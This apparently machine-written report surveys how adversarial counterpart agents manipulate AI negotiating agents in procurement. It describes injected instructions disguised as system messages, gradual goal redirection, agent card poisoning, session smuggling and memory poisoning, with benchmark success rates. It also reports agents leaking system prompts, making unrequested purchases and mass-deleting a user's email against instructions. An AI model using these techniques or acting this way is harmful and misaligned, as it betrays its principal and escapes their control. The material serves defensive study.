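# Manipulation by Adversarial Counterpart Agents in Transactions Between Organizations

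## Agents that bargain for different principals

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for a person or organization, called its principal, by taking actions as well as producing text. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments on behalf of human principals, and that can search, negotiate and transact in markets. When two companies both hand a purchase over to software, two agents with different principals exchange messages and settle the terms, and each is the other's counterpart agent.

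Both principals usually want a deal, but each wants the larger share of its value. A counterpart agent can therefore gain by misleading the agent it deals with. It can hide instructions in its messages, draw out facts that the other principal wants kept private, or make false offers. The other agent cannot protect itself by ignoring all text from outsiders, because it has to read the counterpart's messages to negotiate.

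### The sum at stake

Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating with a seller's agent for 1,000 units of a part. The buyer will pay at most $100 a unit, and the seller will accept no less than $80. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each principal would accept before walking away. The prices between them are the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Each unit sold creates $20 of value, so the two agents have $20,000 to divide. At a price of p dollars, the buyer gains 1,000 × (100 − p) and the seller gains 1,000 × (p − 80), so each $1 increase in the price moves $1,000 from the buyer to the seller.

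| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $90 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Deal at $99 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| Deal at $105 | −$5,000 | $25,000 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

Neither agent initially knows the other side's reservation price, and one that learned it could negotiate a better price. If the seller's agent learned of the buyer's $100 limit, it could refuse everything below $99, and the buyer's agent would have some reason to accept $99 rather than lose the deal. Deadlines, budgets and alternative suppliers matter in the same way, and together with the reservation price they make up the principal's private constraints.

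*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, evaluates agents by whether they advance their principals' economic interests, and the table shows most of the ways they can fail. An agent can give value away to the counterparty, as at $99, accept a deal worse than no deal, as at $105, lose value through delay, or lose all of it when the talks collapse. Once a firm has delegated bargaining to an agent, the agent's offers and acceptances set the terms of the contract. Automation also extends bargaining to suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time, and a systematic error recurs in all of those contracts.

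### One purchase, step by step

The MACH Alliance, a software-industry association, published *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), which describes a prototype similar to the example, built by one of its working groups. A retailer's agent needs 100 tents, may pay up to $94 each, and must keep that limit secret from four supplier agents, each belonging to a different company.

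The purchase begins with a search for suppliers. Sellers write their own directory listings, so they control the product description, the quantity and lead time, and the web address where their agent receives messages. An attractive listing gets the seller into the negotiation. A seller can also set the address to a machine inside the buyer's own network, and the buyer's agent will then fetch whatever the attacker wants. The prototype checks every address against an approved list. It also checks cryptographic credentials that show who an agent is and whether it may make commitments for the organization it represents. One supplier, RidgeLine, advertised the best prices in the directory but failed the credential check, so the buyer never contacted it.

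The counterpart agent controls the content and timing of its messages. It may get the buyer's agent to obey it, if that agent mistakes a sentence in a message for an instruction, or to reveal information, such as a deadline, in answer to a friendly question. The buyer's agent can also leak information without being attacked. In the prototype, it explained its reasoning in prose, and the developers caught it about to send a private figure, once written as "9.168k" and another time in full-width digits. A filter that looked only for the number in its usual form would have missed both.

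With each offer, the seller chooses a price and a justification for it, such as short stock, another waiting buyer or the end of the quarter. The prototype's developers gave their supplier agents real circumstances like these so that they would have reasons to walk away, but a dishonest supplier could invent them. An agent can also get a worse price without being lied to, by bidding against itself. If the seller in the 1,000-unit example asks for $88 per unit and the buyer's agent offers $90, the buyer gives away $2,000. The MACH Alliance group had to write a rule forbidding such counteroffers. An agent also can't press hard for a lower price without another supplier to turn to. Before the group added a competitive supplier, its buyer settled at an average of $91.88 and paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs.

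When a buyer is about to accept an offer, a counterpart can manipulate it mainly through timing. The prototype's buyer bargains with three suppliers at once, and by default the first acceptable reply wins the order, even if a cheaper one would arrive seconds later. A supplier that understood this could exploit it by sending a mediocre offer quickly. To prevent this, the developers made the buyer wait for every supplier's final answer before accepting any offer. In their standard run, this rule let the buyer take one supplier's offer of $91.68 over another's of $92.24.

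At payment, the seller can ask for more than the agents agreed or send different account details. In the prototype, the same budget limits what the agent may agree to and what it may spend, and a person must approve any payment above $9,100. A mandate, which is a signed record of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay, serves a similar purpose. In the runs where a language model did the reasoning, between 53% and 64% of purchases stopped for approval, and the rest went through automatically.

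The counterpart controls the goods at delivery. If the buyer pays $90 each for 1,000 units that turn out to be worth $70 each to it, it loses $20,000, which is as much as both sides together should have gained from the deal. One remedy is to hold the payment in escrow until somebody has judged the goods. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that does this on the Virtuals blockchain platform, where a separate evaluator agent decides whether the delivery meets the terms. They add that the evaluator then becomes a target for attack.

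In a dispute, each party holds its own half of the record and could gain by altering it or denying what it agreed to. The prototype has each company keep a signed log, chained so that later edits show, and the two logs prove the deal when the offer in one matches the acceptance in the other. Proof of the deal doesn't help a principal whose agent agreed to something foolish, so a buyer whose agent paid $99 has no grounds for a dispute. As MACH Alliance points out, when a negotiating agent gets it wrong, the messages still verify and the terms still comply with policy, and the company finds out at the quarterly spending review, if at all.

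### How a message becomes an action

Much of this exposure comes from the way a language model agent handles text. The model takes in one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and produces a continuation. Software around the model assembles the sequence from the principal's instructions, the conversation so far, stored facts and, in a negotiation, the counterpart's latest message. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* that the output may include reasoning, a reply and calls to external tools, which carry out actions such as running a search, a database query or a script. Labels in the sequence mark who supplied each part, and developers train models to give the principal's part more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and the model has no separate input reserved for orders, so it can treat a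 sentence in a supplier's message as an order if it reads like one.

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that makes a model follow the source's wishes instead of its principal's. Stewart Gloster and colleagues give the example of an email that tells an inbox assistant to drop its task and send its login details to a stranger. They also cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Designers of other agents can sometimes remove one of the three, but a negotiating agent's task involves all of them, because it has a reservation price to protect and must read and answer the other side's messages.

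### What the counterpart can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Here, the counterpart can influence the agent only through what it sends. It cannot change the agent's model, rewrite the prompt containing the principal's instructions, or operate the agent's tools directly. It can write any text and make any offer, true or false, and it can adapt over many turns, learning from each reply what worked. It can also return under another name after the buyer has blocked it, so a bad reputation restrains it only where new names are hard to get. A buyer's agent can do all of this to a seller's agent too.

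The model does not cover a supplier that has broken into the buyer's computers. It also does not cover agents that go wrong without being manipulated, like the one that began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, after Yue had told it to confirm before acting.

A counterpart can manipulate an agent through conversation alone. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The clearest public example of one agent manipulating another comes from a competition led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT Sloan, with more than 180,000 negotiations among AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026),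 one of the high performers, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions.

Prompt injection is more familiar from poisoned web pages, but defending a negotiating agent against it is different. Whoever plants text in a web page must usually write it in advance, without seeing how a particular agent responds. An agent can also close a suspicious page and read another, but a negotiating agent that stops reading its counterpart's messages ends the transaction, and in the example it gives up the $10,000 that an even split would have brought its principal. A web page about tents should not change what a shopping agent is trying to do, whereas a seller's message that it cannot go below $92 should affect the buyer's next offer. Defenses therefore have to limit how the counterpart's messages influence the agent without blocking that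 influence entirely.

### How much of this is in use

Large companies already use agents on the buying side. IADS's *Scaling agentic AI in procurement is an organisational challenge* (2026) summarizes a survey by the consultancy BCG of more than 200 chief information officers, procurement leaders and technology buyers. The survey found that most enterprises were piloting or deploying agentic AI, though they usually saw internal benefits before commercial gains with suppliers. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier deals in volumes no human team could handle, and that the resulting terms are binding.

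Transactions with agents on both sides are newer. The most detailed count is in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026), which reports figures from the sourcing-software company Keelvar. Holland founded and runs Keelvar, and so has a stake in this market. By July 2026, agents operated a three-month average of 90% of the purchasing events on Keelvar's platform. Supplier agents first bid to buyer agents in December 2025, in 74 events. In July 2026 they took part in 1,420 events, about 8% of that month's total and nearly triple June's number. Holland predicts that they will take part in more than half by the end of 2027.

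Suppliers in these events encode their pricing rules once, and their agents then submit bids and respond to automated feedback, with little that resembles a conversation. Most of the events are in categories such as freight, parcels and packaging reorders, where a formula sets the price. A bid made up of numbers in fixed fields leaves little room for a hidden instruction, though it can still be false. People still run about 1,700 events a month on the platform, including the largest and most strategic negotiations.

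Consumer retailers are still deciding which agents to admit. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Amazon was blocking third-party shopping agents such as Meta's Muse, while Walmart allowed approved agents under limits that customers set. Walmart announced its Agent Gateway for these agents only in October, as a beta for companies and developers, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Early in the year, several of the agent-payment protocols that Mao and colleagues examined were also still drafts or proposals, though the most mature, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, was in live use.

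Open-ended haggling between agents is still mostly experimental. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees, negotiating in ordinary language and closing deals without human approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. Parallel runs mixed a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. In a more controlled follow-up, employees' agents traded books across six offices, and Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy"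 and notes that agents struggle when they must treat one another as peers with their own goals.

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues with $100 each to spend, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial. It expects companies' agents to work under very different incentives, and says this could lead to problems such as prompt injection and the extraction of private information.

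## The line between manipulation and hard bargaining

A seller's agent that would accept $80 per part may tell the buyer's agent that it cannot go below $92. It may also claim that the part passed a safety test it failed. Either false statement could cost the buyer money, but experienced negotiators expect bluffs about price limits, while a false test result is grounds for a lawsuit. The buyer's agent also has to treat the two differently, because it would rarely buy anything if it broke off talks at every bluff.

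A counterpart agent manipulates another agent when it influences that agent's actions by inducing a mistake in a way the negotiation's accepted rules do not allow. The mistake may be about whose instructions to follow, what the facts are, what to keep private or how good a deal is. Hard bargaining instead influences the agent through offers, refusals and claims that a competent negotiator expects and knows how to weigh.

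### Five kinds of conduct and what they cost

| What the seller's agent does | Example in the 1,000-unit deal | What the buyer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Issues instructions | Hides text in a message to make the buyer's agent accept $105 | Control of its own agent |
| States falsehoods | Reports a test result that the part never achieved | An accurate basis for its decision |
| Draws out private constraints | Asks how much of the buyer's budget remains | Confidentiality, and the bargaining position that depends on it |
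| Applies pressure or framing | Repeats one demand for 40 turns, or presents $97 as a rescue from a $140 list price | Sound judgment of what the deal is worth |
| Bargains hard | Opens at $110, concedes slowly and is ready to walk away | Part of the $20,000, which neither side owns in advance |

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well agents negotiate for their users, compares them to attorneys and financial advisors, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. An agent breaches loyalty if it obeys the seller's hidden instruction, confidentiality if it reveals its deadline, and care if it accepts a false test result without checking it or gives in to repetition. But an agent that wins only $2,000 of the $20,000 from a tough, honest seller may have breached none of these duties.

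A single message can belong in several rows. An invented rival buyer, for example, is both a falsehood and a form of pressure. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, when they sorted 2,583 emails between agents running rival simulated vending businesses. The agents used 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats in 12.6% of the emails. The study defined "manipulation" more narrowly than this report does, as psychological pressure, abuse of a stronger position, and framing that misleads without being demonstrably false.

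They then repeated the sorting with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra as judges. Most disagreements about the flagged emails arose because one judge had overlooked a checkable claim. Disagreements over interpretation were mainly about manipulation, the only flagged category that the researchers had defined without an outside standard. A defense that checks facts therefore has a clearer standard to apply than one that has to recognize pressure.

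The definition leaves out the counterpart's intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several answers, including the view that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. The buyer's agent can ignore the question because it cannot inspect the seller's reasoning, and a false test result does the same damage whether the seller's agent invented it or mixed up its records. Even with reasoning summaries, researchers could seldom determine intent. Li and colleagues found explicit confirmation of it in 33 of the 218 flagged emails that had summaries, and they caution that summaries omit some of a model's reasoning.

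### Four tests for manipulation

On one long-standing view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoned judgment, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. A hidden instruction fits this view, because an agent that follows it never weighs whether $105 is a good price. But a forged test certificate works only if the agent reasons sensibly from what the certificate appears to prove, so the view doesn't cover it. Expanding the definition to include every non-rational influence would make it far too broad, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

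A test based on false belief counts the forged certificate as manipulation. Many philosophers extend the test to other faulty states of mind, such as unwarranted guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this "trickery" view the most influential account but argues that it fails. In a negotiation, the view counts the $92 bluff as manipulation but not the demand repeated for 40 turns, which need not create any false belief. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) applies a numerical version of the test to two agents dividing 100 tokens, and counts it as manipulation when an agent overstates its value by more than 10%. By the same measure, a seller with an $80 floor could claim a floor of $88 but not $92, which overstates the floor by 15%. A fixed threshold makes models easy to compare, but this one treats bluffs that lawyers' professional rules permit as manipulation.

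A third candidate for the line is whether one side exploits a weakness in the other. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target, which would cover the repeated demand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a version for agents called policy exploitation, in which one agent finds a flaw in another and builds a strategy around it. But good negotiators also look for weaknesses, and a seller that holds out for $97 because the buyer has no other supplier is exploiting one legitimately. The buyer's lack of alternatives affects what the deal is worth to it, whereas a model's tendency to give in after 40 repetitions does not, so only a seller that relies on that tendency is manipulating.

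Some cases remain hard to classify. Rudinow imagined a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, but the psychiatrist sees through the act and admits him only because hospital rules require it. A supplier that rushed in a mediocre offer to exploit the MACH Alliance prototype's first-reply default would be using the buyer's agent as the man uses the psychiatrist. The supplier would not be deceiving the agent, and the agent would be following its rule correctly, so the remedy is to change the rule.

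The last test is whether the counterpart broke the rules of the exchange, and it works best for bluffing. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (1968), Albert Carr compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. Critics objected that many people affected by business never agreed to play. Two companies that each send an agent to haggle are much more like poker players. The philosopher Thomas Carson argued in 1993 that misstating one's negotiating position is usually permissible when one has good reason to think the other side is doing the same. But a seller that knows the buyer's agent takes every statement at face value cannot rely on that argument.

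Whether a bluff is manipulative also depends on the relationship between the parties. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems manipulate people, lists bluffing as a manipulative strategy when an assistant does it to its own user. The user has reason to rely on the assistant, but a buyer's agent knows, or should know, that the seller's agent works for the seller.

A test based on rules is only as clear as those rules, and few rules exist specifically for agents. The most developed ones come from contract law and the legal profession.

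### Bluffs and misrepresentations in law

American contract law lets a party undo a contract that it made because of certain false statements. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 162*, part of an influential summary of American case law, defines two kinds. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker means it to secure agreement and either knows that it is false or claims more confidence or evidence than the speaker has. It is material if it would probably persuade a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows that it would probably persuade this particular listener. Either kind is enough if the listener was justified in relying on the statement. A buyer could therefore undo a purchase based on a false test result even if the seller's agent produced the result by accident. Whether a principal is bound by an agreement that its agent was tricked into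 making raises further questions.

The rules for American lawyers are more explicit about bluffing. They put into writing conventions that other negotiators mostly leave unstated, though they do not bind purchasing staff or software. Washington State's version, the Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), bars a lawyer who is representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. An official comment adds that negotiators ordinarily do not take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. That exception covers "We can't go below $92" but not a claim that each unit costs $91 to make when it costs $70. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives a misstated cost figure as an example of a specific, verifiable falsehood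 that goes beyond permissible posturing.

Lawyers still argue about where the exception ends. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" and cites two opinions of the American Bar Association's ethics committee on a lawyer's settlement authority and a client's actual bottom line. On a strict reading, a seller's agent may say that it won't go below $92, but may not falsely say that its principal has authorized nothing lower. Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, is stricter on its face because it omits the word "material" and so covers any statement of fact that the lawyer knows to be false.

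*A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticizes the comment for not identifying the "generally accepted conventions" it relies on or specifying whether both sides must follow the same ones. This is a bigger problem for agents than for lawyers, who at least have common training. Reid and colleagues note that an agent does not automatically know even its own organization's standards of conduct.

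Some other legal systems require more good faith before a contract exists. French law requires the parties to negotiate in good faith, and a party that knows something decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other is legitimately unaware of it. The duty to disclose does not extend to a party's own estimate of value, so a French buyer need not reveal what the parts are worth to it. In Germany, entering negotiations obliges each side to take account of the other's rights and interests. In England, by contrast, the House of Lords rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith in *Walford v Miles* (1992), holding that it was incompatible with the parties' adversarial positions. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids much deceptive selling to consumers but, as Li and colleagues note, does not cover dealings between businesses.

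### Hard cases in the 1,000-unit deal

The buyer's agent cannot wait for a court to rule, and it needs protection from some lawful conduct. A defense can block a message's effect, so that the agent does not act on it however persuasive it seems. It can discount a claim, so that the claim informs the agent's decision without settling it. Or it can leave the agent to bargain. A defense should always block the effect of instructions from the counterpart, because nobody on the seller's side has the authority to direct the buyer's agent.

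Suppose a seller says "This is our final offer" at $97 but would take $90. This is ordinary bargaining because the statement concerns the seller's own intentions, and the buyer's agent should discount it. Accepting $97 earns the buyer $3,000. Countering at $90 earns $10,000 if the seller is bluffing, but if the seller means it, we assume the talks end and the buyer earns nothing. Countering is therefore better unless the agent thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the offer is final. The agent still shouldn't ignore the claim altogether, because sellers sometimes mean it.

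Suppose the seller says that its price will rise by $4 a unit on Friday, and this is true. Waiting would cost the buyer $4,000, which is useful to know even if the seller mentioned it only to hurry the buyer. The buyer's agent has to be able to handle this as ordinary bargaining. An offer that expires in 60 seconds is more troublesome, because the seller makes the deadline true by enforcing it, and the buyer may need longer to check the terms or get a person's approval. The agent may move faster to meet a deadline, but it should not be able to skip a check. If the offer lapses before the checks are done, the buyer has to accept the loss.

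Suppose a seller reports that 38 of its last 40 shipments passed inspection but leaves out that both failures involved the part the buyer wants. Under the comments published by Washington Courts, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts, but a partly true statement can mislead enough to count as a false one. The buyer's agent should discount the record and ask directly whether any shipment of this part has failed. A false answer would then be a specific misstatement, and a refusal to answer would be a warning sign. The answer matters because if one unit in ten turned out to be worthless, a purchase at $92 a unit that seemed to gain the buyer $8,000 would lose it $2,000.

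Suppose a seller claims that a treaty forbids anyone to sell a part for less than $99, and the buyer's model believes it. A human buyer wouldn't believe this, and the seller might later argue that nobody could justifiably have relied on it. The Restatement's definition of materiality gives the buyer a partial answer, since it covers a speaker who knows that the claim will probably persuade this particular listener. Experiments with absurd claims belong with the evidence on deceptive offers, but the right defense does not depend on how often the claims succeed. It should keep the claim from affecting the price until a source other than the seller confirms it. It also can't rely on the model to recognize absurd claims, because the seller is exploiting the model's failure to do so.

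A seller's agent may politely ask for data the deal doesn't require, such as the buyer's annual budget and the date its stock runs out, "to help us plan production". The request may be sincere, it involves no pressure, and commercial custom permits it. It is not clearly manipulative under any of the four tests, yet an answer that moved the price from $90 to $99 would cost the buyer $9,000. The defense should therefore block the disclosure but let the conversation continue. The seller does need some facts, such as a delivery address and a quantity, so the buyer's agent has to judge which ones this deal requires. The theory of contextual integrity approaches that question through the norms of each setting.

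Companies that trade regularly can settle some of these cases in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend writing standards of conduct for agents into contracts or platform terms, to guide the people who build the agents and to help resolve disputes. Such terms could allow bluffs about price limits but require true answers to direct questions about quality, and could require every offer to stay open for a minimum time. A seller that misstated a test result would then breach an agreed rule, and the buyer would not have to prove what negotiators generally accept.

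## Instructions hidden in a counterpart's messages

Suppose the seller in the 1,000-unit deal offers $105 a unit and adds a note telling the buyer's agent to accept at once. If the model treats the note as an order, it calls the tool that accepts offers. The call is well formed and comes from the buyer's own model, with no record of which sentence prompted it, so the software carries it out unless a separate rule caps the price, and the buyer loses $5,000.

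A seller can put hidden instructions in anything the buyer's agent reads. A product description reaches the agent while it is still choosing whom to deal with. A contract attachment offers many pages in which to bury a sentence, and a chat message arrives just as the agent is deciding how to reply. The text can be invisible to people. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes web pages that hide instructions by shrinking them to zero size, placing them off the screen or printing them in white on white. A program that extracts the page's text can still pass them to the model.

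### Overt, disguised and gradual instructions

An overt command tells the agent what to do, such as "choose this seller." *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, reports that agents usually recognize such commands as irrelevant to their task and reject them.

A disguised command imitates text that the agent has reason to obey, such as a message from its operator, an error notice or a protocol rule. One version fakes the end of the seller's text and presents what follows as system instructions. Disguise is a particular problem in negotiation because the counterpart also sends some genuine protocol messages. For example, a seller's software may properly report that an offer failed a format check and ask the buyer's agent to resubmit it. A false report could make the same request and also ask the agent to fill in its maximum price.

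Gradual redirection contains no single instruction that the agent would obviously refuse. Jiang and colleagues build these attacks by finding steps that connect the agent's real task to the attacker's. In their example, an agent is adding an event to a calendar. Injected text gives it a reason to search the user's email, and the search then makes sending an email look natural. A seller could similarly ask the buyer's agent to confirm a delivery date, then to check it against the buyer's production schedule, and then to attach the schedule.

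### Microsoft's simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, compared injected instructions with ordinary sales tricks in simulated markets where assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for businesses. They built two markets, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and one with 100 customers and 300 businesses, using invented data about Mexican restaurants and contractors. Each assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced proposals and paid for one.

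The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted, and at zero otherwise. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid, so an assistant that missed one requirement lost the customer money. When the researchers gave assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The assistants did worse with longer lists of search results. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

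To test manipulation, the researchers let businesses rewrite their own descriptions. Some claimed fake awards and certificates, some invented reviews and crowds of happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rivals. Two other versions contained injected instructions. The basic one was disguised as a system instruction to always choose this business, and the strong one as an emergency alert that the authorities had closed or were investigating its competitors. The researchers then compared the payments the manipulating business received, on a scale from 0 to 3, with what it received using an honest description.

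| Buying agent's model | Fake awards, reviews and warnings | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the emergency alert among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often all payments to the manipulator |
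| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

For the three most resistant models, average payments to the manipulator stayed below 1, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 1.6 under the emergency alert. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper calls it a drop, while a successful attack should raise the manipulator's payments. Small models did badly, but so did GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's flagship, so size does not explain everything. All of these models are now more than a year old.

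Agents that resist injection can still buy carelessly. Across the models, assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though for GPT-4.1 buying from contractors it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). In the 1,000-unit deal, an agent that accepts $97 seconds before a $90 offer arrives pays $7,000 more than it needed to, even if no one lied to it. The MACH Alliance prototype addresses this weakness by waiting for every supplier's final answer.

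The order of the search results affected the stronger models much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. Qwen3-4B chose the third business listed 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% of the time for contractors.

The manipulating businesses wrote their text once and could not revise it when an assistant ignored it. The results therefore cover only fixed text, and a counterpart that writes each message after reading the last reply may succeed more often.

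### What an adaptive counterpart adds

An adversarial counterpart agent gets feedback from every reply and can retry when an attempt fails. It can also build rapport by being helpful for ten turns before it asks for anything improper.

Anthropic's tests show that retries can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt against the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so an attack that fails once evidently tends to fail again. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

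*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compares attacks by an adversarial agent with attacks that use fixed text. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, consists of 238 harmful actions and five simulated teams of agents, including a travel-booking service and a small software company. The adversarial agent keeps up its normal role while trying to persuade the others to take a harmful action within 50 turns. In separate tests, a fixed command to ignore earlier instructions appears either at the end of the user's request or in a tool's output.

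With Llama 70B, the adversarial agent succeeded 82% of the time, against 64% for the command in the user's request and 31% for the command in a tool's output. The tool-output attack is closest to a counterpart's message, because it reaches the agent as outside data. But with Mistral Nemo, the adversarial agent did barely better than the command in the request (59% against 58%), and with Qwen3 all three attacks succeeded between 38% and 41% of the time.

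The comparison also favors the adversarial agent. The researchers placed the adversary in each role and counted an action as achieved if any of these attempts worked, whereas the command in the user's request could come from only one place. The agents also worked on the same team, so they had more reason to trust each other than a buyer has to trust a seller. Nöther and colleagues ran the attacker and its targets on the same model, so a more capable target also faced a more capable attacker. This may explain why more capable models often proved more vulnerable, which seems to contradict the Microsoft results.

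AgentLAB isolates the effect of spreading an attack out. It has 644 test cases in 28 environments. By default, GPT-5.1 plans each attack and judges its progress, and a Qwen-3 model with its safety constraints removed writes the text. Some attacks come from the agent's own user, which a counterpart cannot imitate. Others work through content the agent reads, and the table compares two of these with a single injected command.

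| Model | Single command | Injection over up to 5 turns | Gradual change of objective over up to 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The last column is the most relevant to purchasing. In one version, a shopping agent is told to favor low prices, and the attacker adds text to product descriptions and search results promoting something else, such as a brand. Each addition looks harmless, and sellers control this kind of text. GPT-5.1 rejected almost every individual command but gave up its objective in nearly three-quarters of these cases, so a model that does well on ordinary injection tests can still drift. Some of the added text claims authority or redefines the task,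 while some is closer to persuasion and contains no instruction.

Adding turns helped the attacker more than adding rounds of polishing the text. Against GPT-4o, the multi-turn injection's success rate rose to about 80% as the turn limit increased to five. A counterpart can also prolong an attack through an agent's memory. Jiang and colleagues planted false "user preferences" in ordinary content, and agents saved these preferences and retrieved them in a later task. This worked 38.8% of the time even against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A buyer's agent that keeps notes on its suppliers could carry a planted sentence from one negotiation into the next.

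### Attacks through the Agent2Agent protocol

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different organizations find each other and exchange messages. Each agent publishes a card with its address and a description of its abilities. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that a malicious agent can put instructions in its card. If the receiving system copies the card directly into its model's context, the model may follow those instructions when choosing which agent should do a job.

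In late 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which takes place during a conversation between agents. A user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that the attackers controlled. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked harmless-looking clarification questions. In its answers, the assistant revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the whole history of its session with the user.

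In a second demonstration, the research agent added "processing requirements" to the job, and the assistant bought ten shares the user had never asked for. This version assumed the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had, information the first attack could reveal. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the finished news summary.

The attack exploits the trust between agents that remember a conversation. Unit 42 says it found no flaw in the protocol itself and had not seen the technique used outside its own tests. The "Inject+Voss" agent did use injection against real opponents, but within the MIT competition.

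### Payment instructions on live websites

Attackers have put instructions aimed at AI agents on public websites. Unit 42 found instructions to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation and send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Google searched monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and crude experiments. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archives leave out most social media, so the scan would have missed instructions posted there.

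Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds findings from the security company Forcepoint, including one web page that specified a complete PayPal transaction for an agent to carry out. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites.

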